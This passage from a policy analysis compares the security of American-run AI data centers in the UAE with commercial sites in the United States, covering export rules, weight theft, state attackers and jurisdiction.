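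| Barred customers | In 2024 ByteDance legally rented advanced chips from Oracle inside the country, and the November 2026 rule does not seem to cover servers there. | Since November 2026, large rentals to Chinese companies have required a license. | The Gulf, if operators know their customers |
| Copied weights | Harris and Harris heard of one theft of intellectual property from an AI data center. | No theft is publicly known, but American operators in Abu Dhabi depend on a building that belongs to the G42 group. | The United States |
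| Sabotage from inside | Harris and Harris describe a $20,000 attack that could disable a site for months. | G42 removed its Huawei equipment and separates cooling from the servers, but nobody has published a test of its defenses. | Unclear |
| Military attack or seizure | No foreign military is known to have struck an American data center, and the owner could challenge a seizure in independent courts. | Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the UAE on one day, and the Emirati government controls the police. | The United States, clearly |

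The first two rows mostly concern what outsiders do with chips, and a foreign site with a diligent operator can be as secure as an American one in these areas, or more secure. American sites have the greatest advantage when the attacker is a government.

### Where the Gulf had stricter conditions

Until July 2026, the US government imposed more conditions on Gulf sites than on commercial sites in the United States. Microsoft's license restricted whose models it could train, and G42 had to accept inspections and report its own failures to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS places no such duties on operators in the United States for chips they buy and use there.

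The Diffusion Rule would have widened the difference, because its benchmark was FedRAMP High, which American operators have to meet only for sensitive government data. BIS knew that its domestic rules were looser. According to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, VEUs could rent out chips abroad for running models unless the government put "equivalent restrictions" on computing resources in the United States.

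Stricter rules for Gulf sites don't prove that those sites are more secure than American ones. A large American cloud company may check its customers and vet its administrators at its US sites even if no law requires it, because a scandal would lose it business. The US government also set conditions for the Gulf to make up for things it could do itself in the United States but not there.

### What only territory provides

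If a technician in Texas steals a model's weights, the FBI can get a search warrant, seize the drive and arrest the technician, perhaps before the file reaches a buyer. If the theft happens in Abu Dhabi, American investigators must ask the Emirati authorities to do this. The authorities may well agree, since the UAE wants to protect its reputation, but they would decide how fast to act and what to hand over. If the technician was working for an Emirati agency, the authorities might not help at all.

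The Cloud Act of 2018 gives American courts some authority over data that American cloud companies store abroad. Semafor reported that G42 started building its secure systems partly because the UAE saw the law as a threat to its control over its own data. The encryption that G42 offers as protection against thieves can also keep American investigators from reading data they obtain.

Counterintelligence also depends on which country a data center is in. In the United States, the FBI can watch a suspected Chinese intelligence officer and warn a company that he has been meeting one of its engineers. In the UAE, the Emirati services mainly do this work, and they have their own relations with China. CSIS noted that the Emirati and Chinese air forces held a joint exercise in Xinjiang in July 2024. The war with Iran has since brought the UAE closer to Washington, but Emirati security officers still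 work for their own government.

The American advantage in vetting is smaller than it may seem. Government investigators can search official records and interview an applicant's neighbors, but they normally do this only for people who need a clearance, and most technicians at a commercial site in Texas don't. The clearance system has also had failures. ProPublica reports that hackers linked to the Chinese state stole the personal information of more than 22 million people, mostly applicants for clearances.

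The limits of U.S. security conditions are clearest in air defense. Brookings observes that no agreement with a host country can guarantee the physical safety of a data center. Washington can require a fence as a condition of a license, but license conditions can't guarantee that a site will be safe from Iranian drones.

### Equal to a commercial site, but not against a state

A well-run Gulf site could be as secure as an ordinary American one against criminals and careless or greedy employees. Oracle can use the same software, access rules and monitoring in the UAE as in the United States. American law sets a low minimum for security, and G42 has accepted controls that many American operators never had to accept. IAPS points out that designing security into a site from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Edouard Harris warned in Perrigo's article that the United States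 could end up with dozens of sites that are too hard to upgrade. Most of the Abu Dhabi campus has not been built yet, so its builders could still include strong security in the design.

An operator can buy better locks, but it can't protect a site against a state on its own, because it can't arrest spies, search intelligence files or shoot down missiles. A site in Texas isn't secure against a leading state today either, but the US government could make it much more secure by vetting its staff, sharing intelligence and defending the site, without asking another government's permission. In Abu Dhabi, it would need the cooperation of a government that might itself want what is on the servers. IAPS expects data centers outside the West to be especially vulnerable for similar reasons.

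The security gap between Gulf and American sites will matter more if American sites improve. As an invented example, suppose a developer keeps a model at ten American sites, each with an independent 2% chance per year of losing the weights to a state. The chance that at least one site loses them in a given year is about 18%. Adding another American site would raise this to about 20%, while adding a Gulf site with a 6% chance would raise it to about 23%. If each American site cut its risk to 0.2%, the total would be about 2% with eleven American sites and about 8% with ten American sites and the Gulf site. A weaker site abroad therefore adds little risk while American security is poor, but could become the main source of risk once American security is good.

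The July 2026 rule weakens the case for treating Gulf sites as equal to commercial sites in the United States, although the Gulf sites may be exactly as secure as they were in June. Approved companies in the UAE now decide most of their own security, much as companies in Texas do, but they don't have American police and courts nearby if they make a mistake.

The gap in protection against state attackers existed before the rule, because license conditions could not supply an air force or a counterintelligence service. The rule probably makes the gap matter more, since the approved companies can now bring in as many chips as they can buy and use them to run more valuable models. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, but that would not close the gap, because the servers would still be in Abu Dhabi.
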